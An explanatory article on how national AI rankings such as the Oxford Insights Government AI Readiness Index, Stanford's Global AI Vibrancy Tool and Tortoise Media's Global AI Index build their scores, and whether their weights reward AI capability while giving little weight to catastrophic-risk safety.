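# National AI readiness and vibrancy rankings, and whether they reward faster AI development

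## What a national AI ranking is and how a score is made

A national AI ranking orders countries by a single score for how well placed they are to build or use artificial intelligence. Consultancies, publishers, universities and international bodies produce these rankings, most of them every year. The best known are the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, the Global AI Index started by the news company Tortoise Media, and Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool.

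Governments quote their places in these tables and set targets by them. In December 2025, Uzbekistan's government announced that the country had climbed in the Oxford Insights index, in gov.uz's *Uzbekistan has risen 25 places in two years* (2025). Officials briefing President Shavkat Mirziyoyev on 7 August 2026 cited the country's 62nd place and a target of reaching the top 50 by 2030, according to the President of the Republic of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026). The state news agency's account, UZA's *O‘zbekiston sun’iy intellektda* (2026), reports that the country ranked 87th in 2023 and 70th in 2024, and presents the rise as a sign that the policy, infrastructure, skills and data for AI are taking shape. The plan for meeting the new targets includes more computing power, and Xinhua's *Uzbekistan aims to rank among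 top 50 countries in AI readiness* (2026) reported a proposal to add 70 million dollars to an existing cluster worth 24 million.

The Government AI Readiness Index has a pillar (a group of measurements on one theme) called Resilience. *Uzbekistan improves position in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Ismailov, 2026) gives Uzbekistan's score on it as 39.61, against 79.13 for Governance and 54.7 overall. The pillar's name is little evidence of whether anyone is safer. That depends on what the pillar measures and on what "safer" means.

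Here "safer" means safer from catastrophic risk, which is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI. One example is a pandemic that begins because an AI system helped a small group design and make a new pathogen. Another is a system that its makers can no longer correct or switch off and that keeps acting against people's interests. A wrong AI decision on somebody's welfare claim is a much more common harm, but it is far smaller in scale.

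Both examples concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown exponentially, so only a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, can build these systems. Their decisions about what to build, test and release matter well beyond those two countries, because pathogens cross borders and people anywhere can copy leaked software. A resident of Tashkent bears part of the risk but has no say in those decisions. Uzbekistan, with its 24-million-dollar cluster, is an unlikely source of that risk, so the critic's question applies most to the countries at the top of the tables.

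Three questions remain. The first is what the scores reward. The second is whether a country can score high while the catastrophic risk from its own AI developers grows. The third is whether the rankings encourage a race, either by changing what governments do (social scientists call changes in behaviour caused by being measured "reactivity") or by spreading the idea that one country will win AI by getting there first. These questions need separate answers, because an index could reward computing power without limit and still do no harm if governments ignored it.

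### From indicators to a rank

All of these rankings are composite indices. A composite index combines many separate measurements, or indicators, such as the number of supercomputers in a country, into one score per country. The technique long predates AI rankings. The United Nations has published its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, since 1990. The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It lays out ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the results. A country's place depends most on how the index makers choose, rescale, weight and average the indicators.

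The makers of a ranking first define the concept they want to measure, then look for countable indicators to represent it. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. The OECD handbook advises makers to choose indicators based on the concept rather than on the available data, but this is hard to do. The Stanford team considered the share of businesses that use AI, an obvious indicator, but left it out because the surveys covered too few countries.

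Even the indicators that are kept have missing values. Fattorini and colleagues fill each one with the median of all countries for that year. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who directed the Global AI Index at Tortoise Media, described several other methods in Zicari's *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh* (2020). One was to enter zero where that was probably the true value, as for a country with no recorded "Grandmasters" on the data science site Kaggle. Makers also have to choose between totals, which favour large countries, and figures per head, which can raise the scores of small ones.

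Each indicator then needs a sign, which determines whether a higher value raises or lowers a country's score. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* tells index makers to orient every indicator so that a higher score means better performance "in the concept being measured". The sign therefore depends on the concept. A supercomputer counts as a plus more or less by definition in an index of vibrancy, but it might correctly count as a minus in an index of danger.

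Supercomputers, patents and dollars come in different units, so the makers next put them on a common scale. The usual method is min-max normalisation, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Where more of the thing is bad, the maker subtracts the result from 100.

The index's makers then assign each indicator or pillar a weight, which is the share of the total score it can supply, and calculate a weighted average. Suppose an index covers three invented countries and has two indicators: supercomputers, with a weight of 60 per cent, and government inspectors who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, with a weight of 40 per cent. Both have a positive sign.

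| Country | Supercomputers | Rescaled | Inspectors | Rescaled | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | 110 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 1 |
| Estmark | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 54 | 2 |
| Suderia | 10 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 3 |

Estmark has 60 supercomputers, halfway between Suderia's 10 and Norland's 110, so it gets 50. Its total is 0.6 × 50 plus 0.4 × 60, or 54. Norland has 20 inspectors but gets 0 for them, because the scale gives 0 to the country with the fewest.

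Swapping the weights, so that inspectors count for 60 per cent of the score, reverses the order. Suderia now scores 60, Estmark 56 and Norland 40, although nothing has changed in any of the three countries. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements". That includes equal weights, which reflect a judgement that every item matters equally. Using real data from an older United Nations index of technological achievement, the handbook shows that South Korea ranked second among 23 countries under one weighting method and fifth under equal weights.

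Mousavizadeh conceded to Zicari that the Tortoise weights were subjective, but reported tests in which they made little difference compared with the underlying values. The two findings are compatible, because a country that leads on nearly everything will lead under most weights, while the choice of weights changes the order further down, where a few points separate many countries. In the United Nations data, for example, Finland came first or tied for first under every method the handbook tried.

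Norland's first place in the table also shows compensation, the property of an average that lets a high score on one pillar or indicator make up for a low one on another. Norland ranks first despite coming last on inspectors. The OECD handbook gives a starker example, in which one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both have a plain average of 6. With a geometric average, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, the first country falls to 2.14 while the second stays at 6. A ranking's designer can therefore reduce compensation by using a geometric average instead of a plain one.

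The last step, converting scores to ranks, discards the distances between countries, and min-max normalisation makes ranks move in ways that are easy to misread. If Norland buys 100 more supercomputers, its total stays at 60 because it was already at the maximum. But the top of the scale rises to 210, so Estmark's rescaled figure drops from 50 to 25 and its total drops to 39. Suderia, still on 40, rises to second place without doing anything.

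Changes to an index can have the same effect. Puerta Pereira, in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, describes the 2024 edition of the Oxford Insights index as an average of three pillars, whereas the scores that Ismailov reports for 2025 come from six. Uzbekistan rose from 70th to 62nd between those editions. Some of that rise may be due to Uzbek policy and some to the change in scoring, but the ranks alone don't show how much each contributed.

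### The first rankings and their makers

In 2017, Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, was among the first to propose regularly measuring national progress in AI, including investment, research output and technical achievements. Puerta Pereira traces the Stanford AI Index to this proposal. The Index is a yearly collection of data whose first report came out late that year. The Global AI Vibrancy Tool, from the same project and with Shoham among its authors, combines its data into one score per country, which the Index report does not do. Fattorini and colleagues want the tool to help policymakers identify effective policies and investments, show industry leaders where AI hubs are emerging, and let the public see how their country compares. Users can change the weight given to each measure.

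Oxford Insights published its first ranking in December 2017. IoT Tech News (2017) reported that the United Kingdom had come top, and quoted the researchers' warning of "stiff competition" from other countries that wanted first place. Oxford Insights' *2019 Government AI Readiness Index* (2019) describes a narrower aim than that language suggests, which was to find out how well placed national governments were to take advantage of AI in their own operations and in public services. The 2017 edition covered OECD members, and the 2019 edition, supported by Canada's International Development Research Centre, covered 194 countries and territories.

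Oxford Insights also works with governments that it ranks. gov.uz's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (2026) describes cooperation with the consultancy between 2024 and 2026 that produced strategic documents on AI in the public sector, ethical frameworks and procurement rules. According to Puerta Pereira's list, the indicators in the 2024 edition of the index included a national AI strategy and ethical principles. This need not involve anything improper, since a government that takes good advice on readiness should become readier and score higher. But a government can also rise by producing the kinds of document that the index counts, so it matters a good deal what those documents do in practice.

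Tortoise Media launched the Global AI Index in London on 3 December 2019. Mousavizadeh told Zicari that the first request came from three governments that wanted a detailed index to help them set and track their AI strategies. The first edition covered 54 countries that had already made AI a high national priority, for instance by publishing a strategy or appointing a minister. The index was organised around capacity, meaning the ability to generate and sustain AI solutions now and in the future.

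The International Monetary Fund later introduced its AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 countries and measures how ready an economy is to adopt AI, regardless of who built it. According to Puerta Pereira, the index averages scores for digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and legal frameworks. New rankings are still appearing, including *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026), which the Swiss business school IMD published in November 2026.

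None of these stated purposes is to measure catastrophic risk, and the Global AI Index also deliberately left out the related subject of ethics. When Zicari asked where ethics came in, Mousavizadeh answered that the team had decided to measure only capacity and activity, and planned a separate index for ethics. Mousavizadeh explained that nobody yet agreed on the most ethical way to develop and adopt AI, so it was harder to pick variables that would show one country doing better than another. That is a fair difficulty, though choosing indicators for capacity also takes judgement, as the subjective weights show. The OECD's *AI Index*, the outline of a planned measure, cites demand from policy makers for a framework that would assess both the trustworthiness and the innovativeness of AI policies and practices.

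## What the three main rankings measure

Oxford Insights scores governments, Stanford's team scores the amount of AI activity in a whole country, and Tortoise Media scores a country's capacity for AI. Because the rankings measure different things, a country can do well in one and worse in another without either being wrong. China came second in Stanford's ranking for 2023 and eighth in the Oxford Insights index for 2025.

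### The Government AI Readiness Index

Until 2024, this index was about public services. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) built the score from 39 indicators in ten groups and three pillars, and the 2024 edition used 40 indicators. *Data Critique*, a web page from a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the 2024 edition as assessing how ready governments were to use AI in delivering public services. It also explains that scores were plain averages at every level, so each of the three pillars (Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure) supplied a third of the total. Two thirds of the score therefore came from a country's technology industry, data and infrastructure. That is defensible, since a ministry can't use AI that nobody can supply or run, but it means the index was never a measure of governments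 alone.

For 2025, Oxford Insights changed the question behind its index to "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for the change. First, public services are only one of the ways AI can benefit people, alongside better schools and hospitals and the private firms that a government supports or buys from. Second, they wanted an index that governments could use for broader recommendations. Third, good results are not inevitable. As AI systems become more capable and more widely used, the harms grow in scale and severity, and limiting them becomes part of a government's job. This third reason could have made the index a measure of safety as well as use, but how far it did depends on the pillars and their weights.

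The 2025 edition covers 195 countries and uses 69 indicators, which Iida and colleagues group into 14 dimensions and six pillars. The pillars follow a theory of how government action leads to public benefit. A government with enough Policy Capacity sets rules (Governance) and secures computing power and data (AI Infrastructure). It can then use AI itself (Public Sector Adoption) and help the technology spread through the economy (Development and Diffusion), while building the Resilience society needs to cope with the change. The index is meant to be neutral about how governments do this, so its measures allow for regulation by either statute or voluntary codes.

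| Pillar | What it covers | Share of total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | A national plan for AI, resources for it, international cooperation | 10% | 92.50 | 92.50 |
| Governance | Principles and rules that protect rights and public interests | 15% | 82.50 | 91.14 |
| AI Infrastructure | Computing power, technical networks, usable data | 25% | 91.77 | 78.36 |
| Public Sector Adoption | Testing and use of AI in government, online public services | 15% | 92.87 | 49.02 |
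| Development and Diffusion | The AI industry, skilled people, use of AI by firms and researchers | 25% | 88.16 | 74.67 |
| Resilience | Handling of social, economic and environmental effects, preparation for security risks | 10% | 78.28 | 77.34 |
| Total | | 100% | 88.36 | 76.27 |

The shares in this table are a calculation, as is China's total. Iida and colleagues give every country's six pillar scores and some countries' totals, but no weights. The listed shares connect the two sets of numbers. For the United States:

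0.10 × 92.50 + 0.15 × 82.50 + 0.25 × 91.77 + 0.15 × 92.87 + 0.25 × 88.16 + 0.10 × 78.28 = 88.37

The published total is 88.36, and rounding explains the difference. The same weights reproduce 13 other published totals to within 0.01, including those for France (80.81), the United Kingdom (77.75), Canada (74.66), Brazil (69.55), Chile (59.30) and Fiji (37.26). They also put the top ten countries in the published order. With only six weights to adjust, tuning alone is unlikely to produce such a close fit to fourteen totals. Equal weights do not fit, because they would give the United Kingdom 80.91 instead of 77.75.

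Two pillars, "AI Infrastructure" and "Development and Diffusion", make up half of the total. Under the old design, technology, data and infrastructure made up two thirds. The difference went to policy, public services and the new "Resilience" pillar.

The calculation also reveals errors that remain in the published report. Its chapter on the Pacific puts Australia ninth with 73.11 points, which is too low because Canada is twelfth with 74.66. Australia's pillar scores add up to 75.73, which fits ninth place. The same chapter ranks New Zealand 38th, but the full table ranks it 37th. These figures come from a corrected edition of January 2026, which replaced the December scores. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the December scores, which put China sixth. The corrected score for Uzbekistan's Resilience is 38.04, slightly below the 39.61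 that Ismailov quoted.

The top ten in the corrected edition are the United States, France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, South Korea, Germany, Singapore, China, Australia and Norway. The United States leads France by more than seven points, but only about a point and a half separates third place from eighth. North America averages 81.51, Western Europe 64.42 and Sub-Saharan Africa 29.12.

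China's rank depends heavily on one pillar, Public Sector Adoption, where it scores 49.02. That pillar accounts for more than half of China's 12-point gap to the United States, and ten more points on it would have lifted China to third. Iida and colleagues think the index probably understates China's abilities, because outsiders get little information about government projects and little access to data on deployment. The low score may therefore reflect missing evidence as much as a shortage of AI in Chinese public services. The Development and Diffusion pillar, where China ranks second in the world, is a better guide to how advanced Chinese AI is.

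A government earns points for Policy Capacity largely by having a plan and committing to it. Canada, Chile, China, Denmark and the United States all score 92.50, and Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom all score 100. These ties suggest that the pillar is scored on a few yes-or-no or stepped items, such as whether a national strategy exists. Switzerland scores 39.00 and ranks 26th overall. It would rank 14th if it had the American score on this pillar, even with no change in its laboratories or laws.

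Governance covers the principles a government uses to shape how AI is developed and used, its own practice in the public sector, and the conditions for complying with regulation. Ireland has the highest score, 94.57, and China scores well above the United States. The definition refers to people's rights and the interests of society, which covers discrimination and privacy as much as catastrophic harm, so a country could score highly without any rules for frontier AI.

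Iida and colleagues list California's Senate Bill 53 among the events of 2025 and describe it as the first regulation in the United States of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The law sets risk monitoring and transparency requirements for developers, strengthens whistleblower protections, and allows fines of up to $1 million. Iida and colleagues don't connect it to any indicator, so it is unclear whether a state law of this kind affects the national score.

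Resilience comes closest to covering catastrophic risk. Under the published definition, a resilient government manages the social, economic and environmental effects of widespread AI and is "actively monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security". The first part would cover job losses and the water used by data centres, and the second would cover a pandemic made with the help of AI, though the definition doesn't mention pandemics.

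Iida and colleagues repeatedly link this pillar to AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. They attribute the Pacific's fifth place among nine regions on Resilience to Australia and New Zealand having set up such institutes and joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In East Asia, they note that the four top countries belong to the network or have their own body for monitoring AI risk. They also considered national strategies in Sub-Saharan Africa, where thirteen countries commit to monitoring AI risks but only four set out a detailed method for assessing them. Kenya is the region's only member of the network.

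Kenya also ranks 18th on Resilience, with 70.74, ahead of Canada (67.57), the Netherlands (66.61) and Finland (62.00). Factors other than the network must contribute to that result, but it illustrates the limits of counting institutions. Membership of a network is much easier to verify than whether an institute can see a company's model before release, or whether a bad test result would delay anything. Those powers would matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, but a country's list of achievements might still include an institute that lacks them.

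The United States ranks ninth on Resilience and China eleventh. Iceland, with 76.53, and Poland, with 75.73, are just behind them, though neither is a centre of frontier development. The pillar's definition does not adjust for the number or power of the systems that a country's companies build, so countries with similar scores can be in very different situations.

### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

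Stanford's tool covers far fewer countries, 36 in the version that Fattorini and colleagues describe. They generally required data for at least 70 per cent of the indicators, averaged over three years, but made exceptions for Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey because of their strategic importance. The tool has 42 indicators in eight pillars, all based on public data. Most are specific to AI, such as AI patents or investment in AI start-ups.

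| Pillar | Weight (0–10) | Share of total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and Development | 10 | 28.57% | Papers, citations, patents, AI models, open-source projects |
| Economy | 8 | 22.86% | Investment, new companies, hiring, skills, migration of AI workers |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.14% | Supercomputers, their speed, semiconductor exports, internet speed |
| Policy and Governance | 4 | 11.43% | A national AI strategy, AI laws, mentions of AI in parliament |
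| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.71% | Papers on responsible AI submitted to six conferences |
| Education | 2 | 5.71% | AI degree courses taught in English |
| Public Opinion | 2 | 5.71% | Amount and tone of social media discussion about AI |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.86% | Balance between women and men among AI workers on LinkedIn |

Four senior members of the AI Index team set the weights. Each separately rated every pillar and indicator, and the team took the median of the four ratings. A pillar's share is its weight divided by 35, the sum of all eight pillar weights, so Research and Development gets 10 ÷ 35, or 28.57 per cent. Fattorini and colleagues considered statistical methods that derive weights from the data, but noted that these can make the result harder to interpret. They also thought equal weights might oversimplify.

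The four raters considered data quality as well as importance, so a low weight doesn't necessarily mean they thought a pillar unimportant. They regarded Responsible AI and Education as relatively important parts of vibrancy, but both got a 2. Education was marked down for a bias towards English-speaking countries, and Responsible AI for patchy international data and a likely overlap with Research and Development, since both pillars count papers. Public Opinion also got a 2, but because the team thought it less relevant. The 5.71 per cent weight is therefore not a fair measure of how much Stanford thinks responsible AI matters, though it affects a country's score in the same way whatever the reason for it.

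The team lowered the weights of other pillars for similar reasons. Economy got 8 because it lacked measures of adoption, Infrastructure got 6 because it had no figures on data centres, and Policy and Governance got 4 partly because it lacked data on things like government budgets for AI. Three indicators got a weight of zero because they covered fewer than two fifths of the countries, so 39 of the 42 affect the scores.

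Multiplying an indicator's share of its pillar by the pillar's share of the total gives its share of the whole score. The results are sometimes surprising:

| Indicator | Share of the whole score |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity of supercomputers | 4.63% |
| Semiconductor exports | 4.63% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.40% |
| Number of AI laws passed | 4.40% |
| Number of supercomputers | 4.17% |
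| Number of notable machine learning models | 3.67% |
| Private investment in AI | 3.63% |

So a country can gain more points by having a strategy, a yes-or-no item, than by leading the world in the number of notable AI models it produces. The strategy item may still have little effect on the ranking, because most countries get full marks on it. Models, investment and supercomputers can separate countries, because the leaders are far ahead of the rest.

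The entry for AI laws is the number of bills enacted. An act that pays for new computing centres adds one to the count, and so does an act that obliges companies to test dangerous models. Fattorini and colleagues describe the policy and public opinion sub-index as a measure of the level of activity. The United States passed 23 AI-related laws between 2017 and 2023, and the United Kingdom had the most mentions of AI in parliamentary proceedings in 2023, but these figures do not measure what the laws or debates achieved.

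Responsible AI is the only pillar whose listed topics include safety, along with data governance, explainability, fairness, privacy and transparency. The pillar counts papers submitted to six academic conferences. A country could score well with work on fairness alone, and its researchers' papers might have no influence on what local companies do. Fattorini and colleagues say that the count was not meant to represent a country's whole record and leaves out, for example, whether businesses put responsible AI into practice. They included the pillar to emphasize the subject's importance and encourage other researchers to develop better measures.

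In the ranking for 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17, the United Kingdom 27.21 and India 25.54. The United States led China by about 30 points, while only 9 points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth. Much of the American lead came from private investment in AI, which was 67.22 billion dollars in the United States and 7.76 billion in China, and from notable machine learning models, of which American organisations produced 61 and Chinese organisations 15. China granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States.

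A single strong year can raise a smaller country's rank considerably. The United Arab Emirates came fifth, partly because it was among the top three countries for two kinds of investment, minority stakes and public offerings. Fattorini and colleagues warn that unusual values can distort one year's ranking, and they planned to add averages over three or five years.

The tool can also divide the figures by population, which puts Luxembourg first with 46.84, ahead of Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. These per-capita scores help in judging how well a small country does with the resources it has, but they are less useful for assessing catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous whatever the population of the country where it was built.

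Stanford's November 2025 update raised the American score to 78.60 and lowered China's to 36.95 and India's to 21.59. Normalised scores also fall when the leader pulls away or the indicators change, so these figures are better evidence of a widening American lead than of a decline in Chinese or Indian AI.

Users adjust the weights with sliders from 0 to 10, one for each pillar and indicator. Moving only Responsible AI from 2 to 10 raises its share from 5.71 to about 23 per cent. This is an advantage over a fixed ranking because readers can see how much a country's place depends on the team's choice of weights. But the sliders only redistribute weight among the indicators the team has already included. A user who cares about catastrophic risk can make conference papers count four times as much, but has no slider for safety tests, serious incidents or the security of model files.

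### The Global AI Index

Tortoise Media's index grew from 54 countries in its first edition to 83 in 2024. Fattorini and colleagues count 122 indicators in it, nearly three times as many as in their own tool, though they caution that some index makers count a total and the same figure per person as two indicators. The Tortoise index also includes general measures of science and technology, such as total public spending on research and development, which partly reflects a country's ability to do AI but isn't specific to it.

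The index has three pillars, divided into seven sub-pillars. Implementation covers talent, infrastructure and the operating environment, meaning regulation and public attitudes. Innovation covers research and development. Investment covers commercial activity and government strategy. Users can look at countries by absolute size or relative to their population and economy. In the 2024 edition, the United States ranked first and China second, followed by Singapore and the United Kingdom.

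None of the seven sub-pillars covers safety, consistent with the decision to leave ethics out. The operating environment sub-pillar can include rules for AI, and the government strategy sub-pillar can include official plans, but in an index of capacity a rule matters for whether it helps or hinders the growth of AI. After Tortoise Media took over The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, in 2025, the index's successor came out under the newspaper's name.

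The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which concerns only the adoption of AI, is narrower than any of these and uses 29 indicators.

### The share of each score that concerns safety

The three indices group their measures differently, so comparing them requires sorting their pillars into common categories. Capability covers research, skilled people, money and computing power. Adoption covers the use of AI by governments and businesses, and governance covers plans, laws and rules. Safety is the hardest category to fill, because no index has a pillar for catastrophic risk. The closest are Oxford Insights' Resilience pillar and Stanford's Responsible AI pillar. Counting all of each pillar as safety overstates safety's share, since Resilience also covers jobs and the environment, and Responsible AI also covers fairness and privacy.

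Development and Diffusion is also hard to classify, because it combines the strength of the AI industry with the use of AI by ordinary firms. The table counts all of it as capability. Its three parts are human capital, the maturity of the industry and the spread of the technology. If they have equal weight, counting the last as adoption would make the Oxford Insights index about 42 per cent capability and 23 per cent adoption.

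Stanford's zero for adoption reflects the lack of usable surveys on business use, although the hiring figures in its Economy pillar probably capture some adoption. Its "other" column consists of Public Opinion and Diversity. The table counts sub-pillars for the Tortoise index, and these may not have equal weight.

The shares show how much each subject can contribute to a score. They don't show whether having more of what an indicator counts is good, and in Stanford's formula an increase in any indicator raises the score. They also don't show how much neglecting a subject lowers a country's score, which depends on how far its strengths in other subjects make up for the weakness.

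| Ranking | Capability | Adoption | Governance | Safety, at most | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, 2025 | 50% | 15% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Stanford, 2024 weights | 74% | 0% | 11% | 6% | 9% |
| Tortoise Media, 2024 | 5 of 7 sub-pillars | none | 2 of 7 sub-pillars | none | none |

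## Counting compute, talent and adoption as good without limit

Capability supplies about half of the Oxford Insights score and about three quarters of Stanford's. Critics object that a country can only gain by having more of it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Computing power, AI models, investment, skilled people and adoption carry a positive sign at every level, so more always counts as better.
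2. Beyond some point, more of these things can raise the danger from AI.
3. A country's score can therefore rise while the danger from its AI rises too.

*Why AI readiness rankings are misleading India*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer by a theoretical physicist and AI adviser, makes a version of this argument. It says that a framework which treats readiness as more models, more pilots, more data and more computing power is "measuring exposure". The article is about welfare payments and tax decisions, where the stakes are much lower, but the same reasoning applies to catastrophic risks.

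The conclusion follows if the claims about signs and danger are both true. The claim about signs is easier to test, because no formula can settle whether capability raises catastrophic risk in practice. That depends on how well developers control their systems.

### Which way each indicator counts

Stanford's 2024 design fits the critics' description closely. Fattorini and colleagues put every indicator through the same min-max formula, subtract none from 100, and allow no negative weights. The formula is also linear, so a country's fiftieth supercomputer adds as many points as its second. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a later release with a shorter list of indicators, so the calculations below apply only to the 2024 design.

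The critics' conclusion needs one correction, because a country that already has the maximum, like the invented Norland with its supercomputers, gains no points by adding more, although the other countries' scores fall. China is further down the scale on notable models, so it gains points with each extra one. A country that is catching up can therefore raise its score as the danger rises, while the leader can only widen its lead. This is little reassurance, since most readers of a ranking care about the lead.

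Stanford's score measures computing power mainly by the number of supercomputers in a country and their combined speed, which together account for 8.8 points out of 100. Both figures come from the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest machines. A computer that forecasts the weather counts as much as one of equal speed that trains AI. The critics are right that more computing power raises a country's score, but these measures are only loosely connected to frontier AI.

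Oxford Insights words its aim more carefully. Iida and colleagues ask whether a country has "adequate compute capacity", which suggests that a country could have enough. If the AI Infrastructure pillar stopped giving points once a country had enough, several rich countries would probably be level at or near the top, as they are on Policy Capacity. Instead, the United States gets 91.77, China 78.36, France 76.27 and Singapore 74.46. The pillar also covers data and networks, so this evidence is indirect, but the scores seem to measure how much a country has compared with others rather than whether it has enough.

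Notable models account for 3.67 points, and a country scores higher the more of them it has. A small translation model and a system that can help design a pathogen each add one to the count, if they are notable enough to be listed. A country whose companies replaced ten modest models with one far more powerful system would lose points, although it might have become more dangerous. The count can therefore mislead both critics who treat it as a measure of danger and enthusiasts who treat it as a measure of progress.

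Investment counts for more than models in the Stanford score. Four investment indicators (private funding, mergers, minority stakes and public offerings) together supply about 12 points. A dollar invested in a start-up that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities counts the same as a dollar invested in one that builds AI systems. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts American investment in AI at 285.88 billion dollars in 2025 and the number of reported AI incidents that year at a record 362. The 2024 vibrancy design includes investment but has no indicator for incidents, so reported harm does not lower a country's score. Leaving incidents out is defensible, because more reports can mean better reporting, and it is hard to assign an incident to a country when a company in one country sells a system to people in another.

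Stanford also counts the net flow of AI workers into a country per 10,000 LinkedIn members, for 2.18 points. Migration alone doesn't change the number of AI workers in the world, though it may concentrate them in the places that already build the most powerful systems. The measure also counts someone who moves to San Francisco to work on safety the same as someone who moves there to train larger models. Migration therefore doesn't obviously increase the danger from AI, and in some cases it would reduce it.

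Another labour indicator comes closer to rewarding speed. It measures the year-on-year change in the ratio of the AI hiring rate to the overall hiring rate. In India the ratio grew by 16.8 per cent in 2023. A country that hires many AI workers at a steady rate would show no growth, and would score below a country that hires few but is speeding up. This indicator also supplies 2.18 points.

Stanford's tool does not include adoption, but Oxford Insights has a separate pillar for it, Public Sector Adoption. The pillar's published definition is conditional, saying that a government should test AI and expand its use "where AI proves effective". An article in The Pioneer objects that no ranking records how many automated decisions a government could review or overturn in a day, or how long a wrong one takes to correct. The article cites a 2022 audit by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, which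 found that eligible people lost welfare payments because of failed identity checks and mismatched data, and that front-line officials could not override the system in time. India scores 79.07 for Public Sector Adoption, ahead of the United Kingdom's 68.93.

These are ordinary harms, and many of them came from simpler software than today's AI. Adoption is less closely linked to catastrophic risk than the other indicators are, because routine uses, such as a chatbot in a tax office, don't involve work as dangerous as making pathogens. If adoption does contribute to that risk, it does so by making states dependent on AI. A state that can't pause its automated systems without stopping its services would find it harder to switch them off in an emergency.

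The method doesn't require any of this, since index makers often reverse an indicator's sign so that a higher value lowers a country's score. Puerta Pereira lists the gender gap in internet access among the indicators of Oxford Insights' 2024 edition, and the cost of internet access among those of the International Monetary Fund's index. Neither index would make sense if a wider gap or a higher price raised a country's score. The 2024 Oxford edition also included the time that firms spend dealing with government regulations, in a group of indicators about whether the technology sector has the right conditions for innovation, so more time presumably lowered the score. A mandatory safety test also takes up a firm's time, so requiring one would presumably lower a country's score, which is the opposite of what the critics want.

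Stanford's design even has two indicators for which the best value lies in the middle. One compares the share of women on LinkedIn who work in AI with the share of men, dividing the smaller by the larger. If the shares are 2 and 4 per cent, the result is 0.5. If the men's share then doubles to 8 per cent, the country has more AI talent, but the result drops to 0.25. The other indicator measures the balance between universities and companies in making notable models:

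balance = 1 − (universities' share² + companies' share²)

The balance is 0 where companies make every model and 0.5 where they make half. This indicator is one of the three with a weight of zero, but Fattorini and colleagues still wrote its formula so that more company models can lower the result, because their idea of vibrancy called for balance. They scored computing power and investment linearly, so more of either always raises the score.

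### When the public worries

Stanford's 2024 design scores countries higher when social media posts about AI are more favourable, which assumes that favourable public opinion is good. The indicator subtracts negative mentions from positive ones, so that +100 means every conversation is favourable and −100 means every one is hostile. After rescaling, the country with the most favourable posts gets 100 and the one with the least favourable gets 0. The indicator accounts for about 2.2 points of the total, more than the responsible AI papers at any one of the six conferences that Stanford counts.

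A country's score therefore falls when its public grows more worried, if the worry shows up in posts. It may not, because people who post about AI differ from adults in general. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to use surveys, but found that pollsters don't always repeat them each year and that the questions change.

A fall from the middle of the scale to the bottom would have a tiny effect on the main ranking, because it would lower the United States' score by 1.1 points and the country leads by 30. Worried people also post more, and the same pillar gives up to 3.5 points for the number of posts and the country's share of the worldwide conversation, so widespread, vocal alarm could raise the score on balance.

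Tone matters more in Stanford's separate sub-index for policy, governance and public engagement, where it supplies about 13 points of the score under the default weights. The United States leads the sub-index with 63.14, followed by the United Kingdom with 60.21. If the tone of American posts had been a quarter of the scale lower, the United Kingdom would have ranked first, even though the table's title suggests that it is about governance.

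Fattorini and colleagues justify counting favourable public opinion towards a country's score by arguing that it affects how widely people adopt AI and leaves countries better placed to use AI for national development. This is plausible if fear is the main obstacle to useful technology. But people can also worry about pace, and someone who uses AI every day may still think companies are building it too quickly. Anyone who shares that view would want favourable opinion to lower a country's score or not to count at all. Data seem unlikely to settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the public is right.

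### What a pause would do to the score

A country that deliberately slows its AI development is a harder test for these rankings. Suppose first that one American company stops training its most capable models for two weeks to fix its safety precautions, and adds a system that can halt any job on its computers.

The rankings would probably record none of this. Stanford's tool uses calendar-year totals, and two weeks are unlikely to change how many notable models a country produces. A supercomputer counts whether it is running or idle. The count of laws changes only if a parliament acts, and the Responsible AI pillar would move only if somebody submitted a paper on the subject to one of its conferences. Oxford Insights defines Resilience by what governments do, and the Global AI Index has no sub-pillar for safety. A short pause therefore leaves a country's score unchanged, and a computing cluster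 with a working halt system counts the same as one without.

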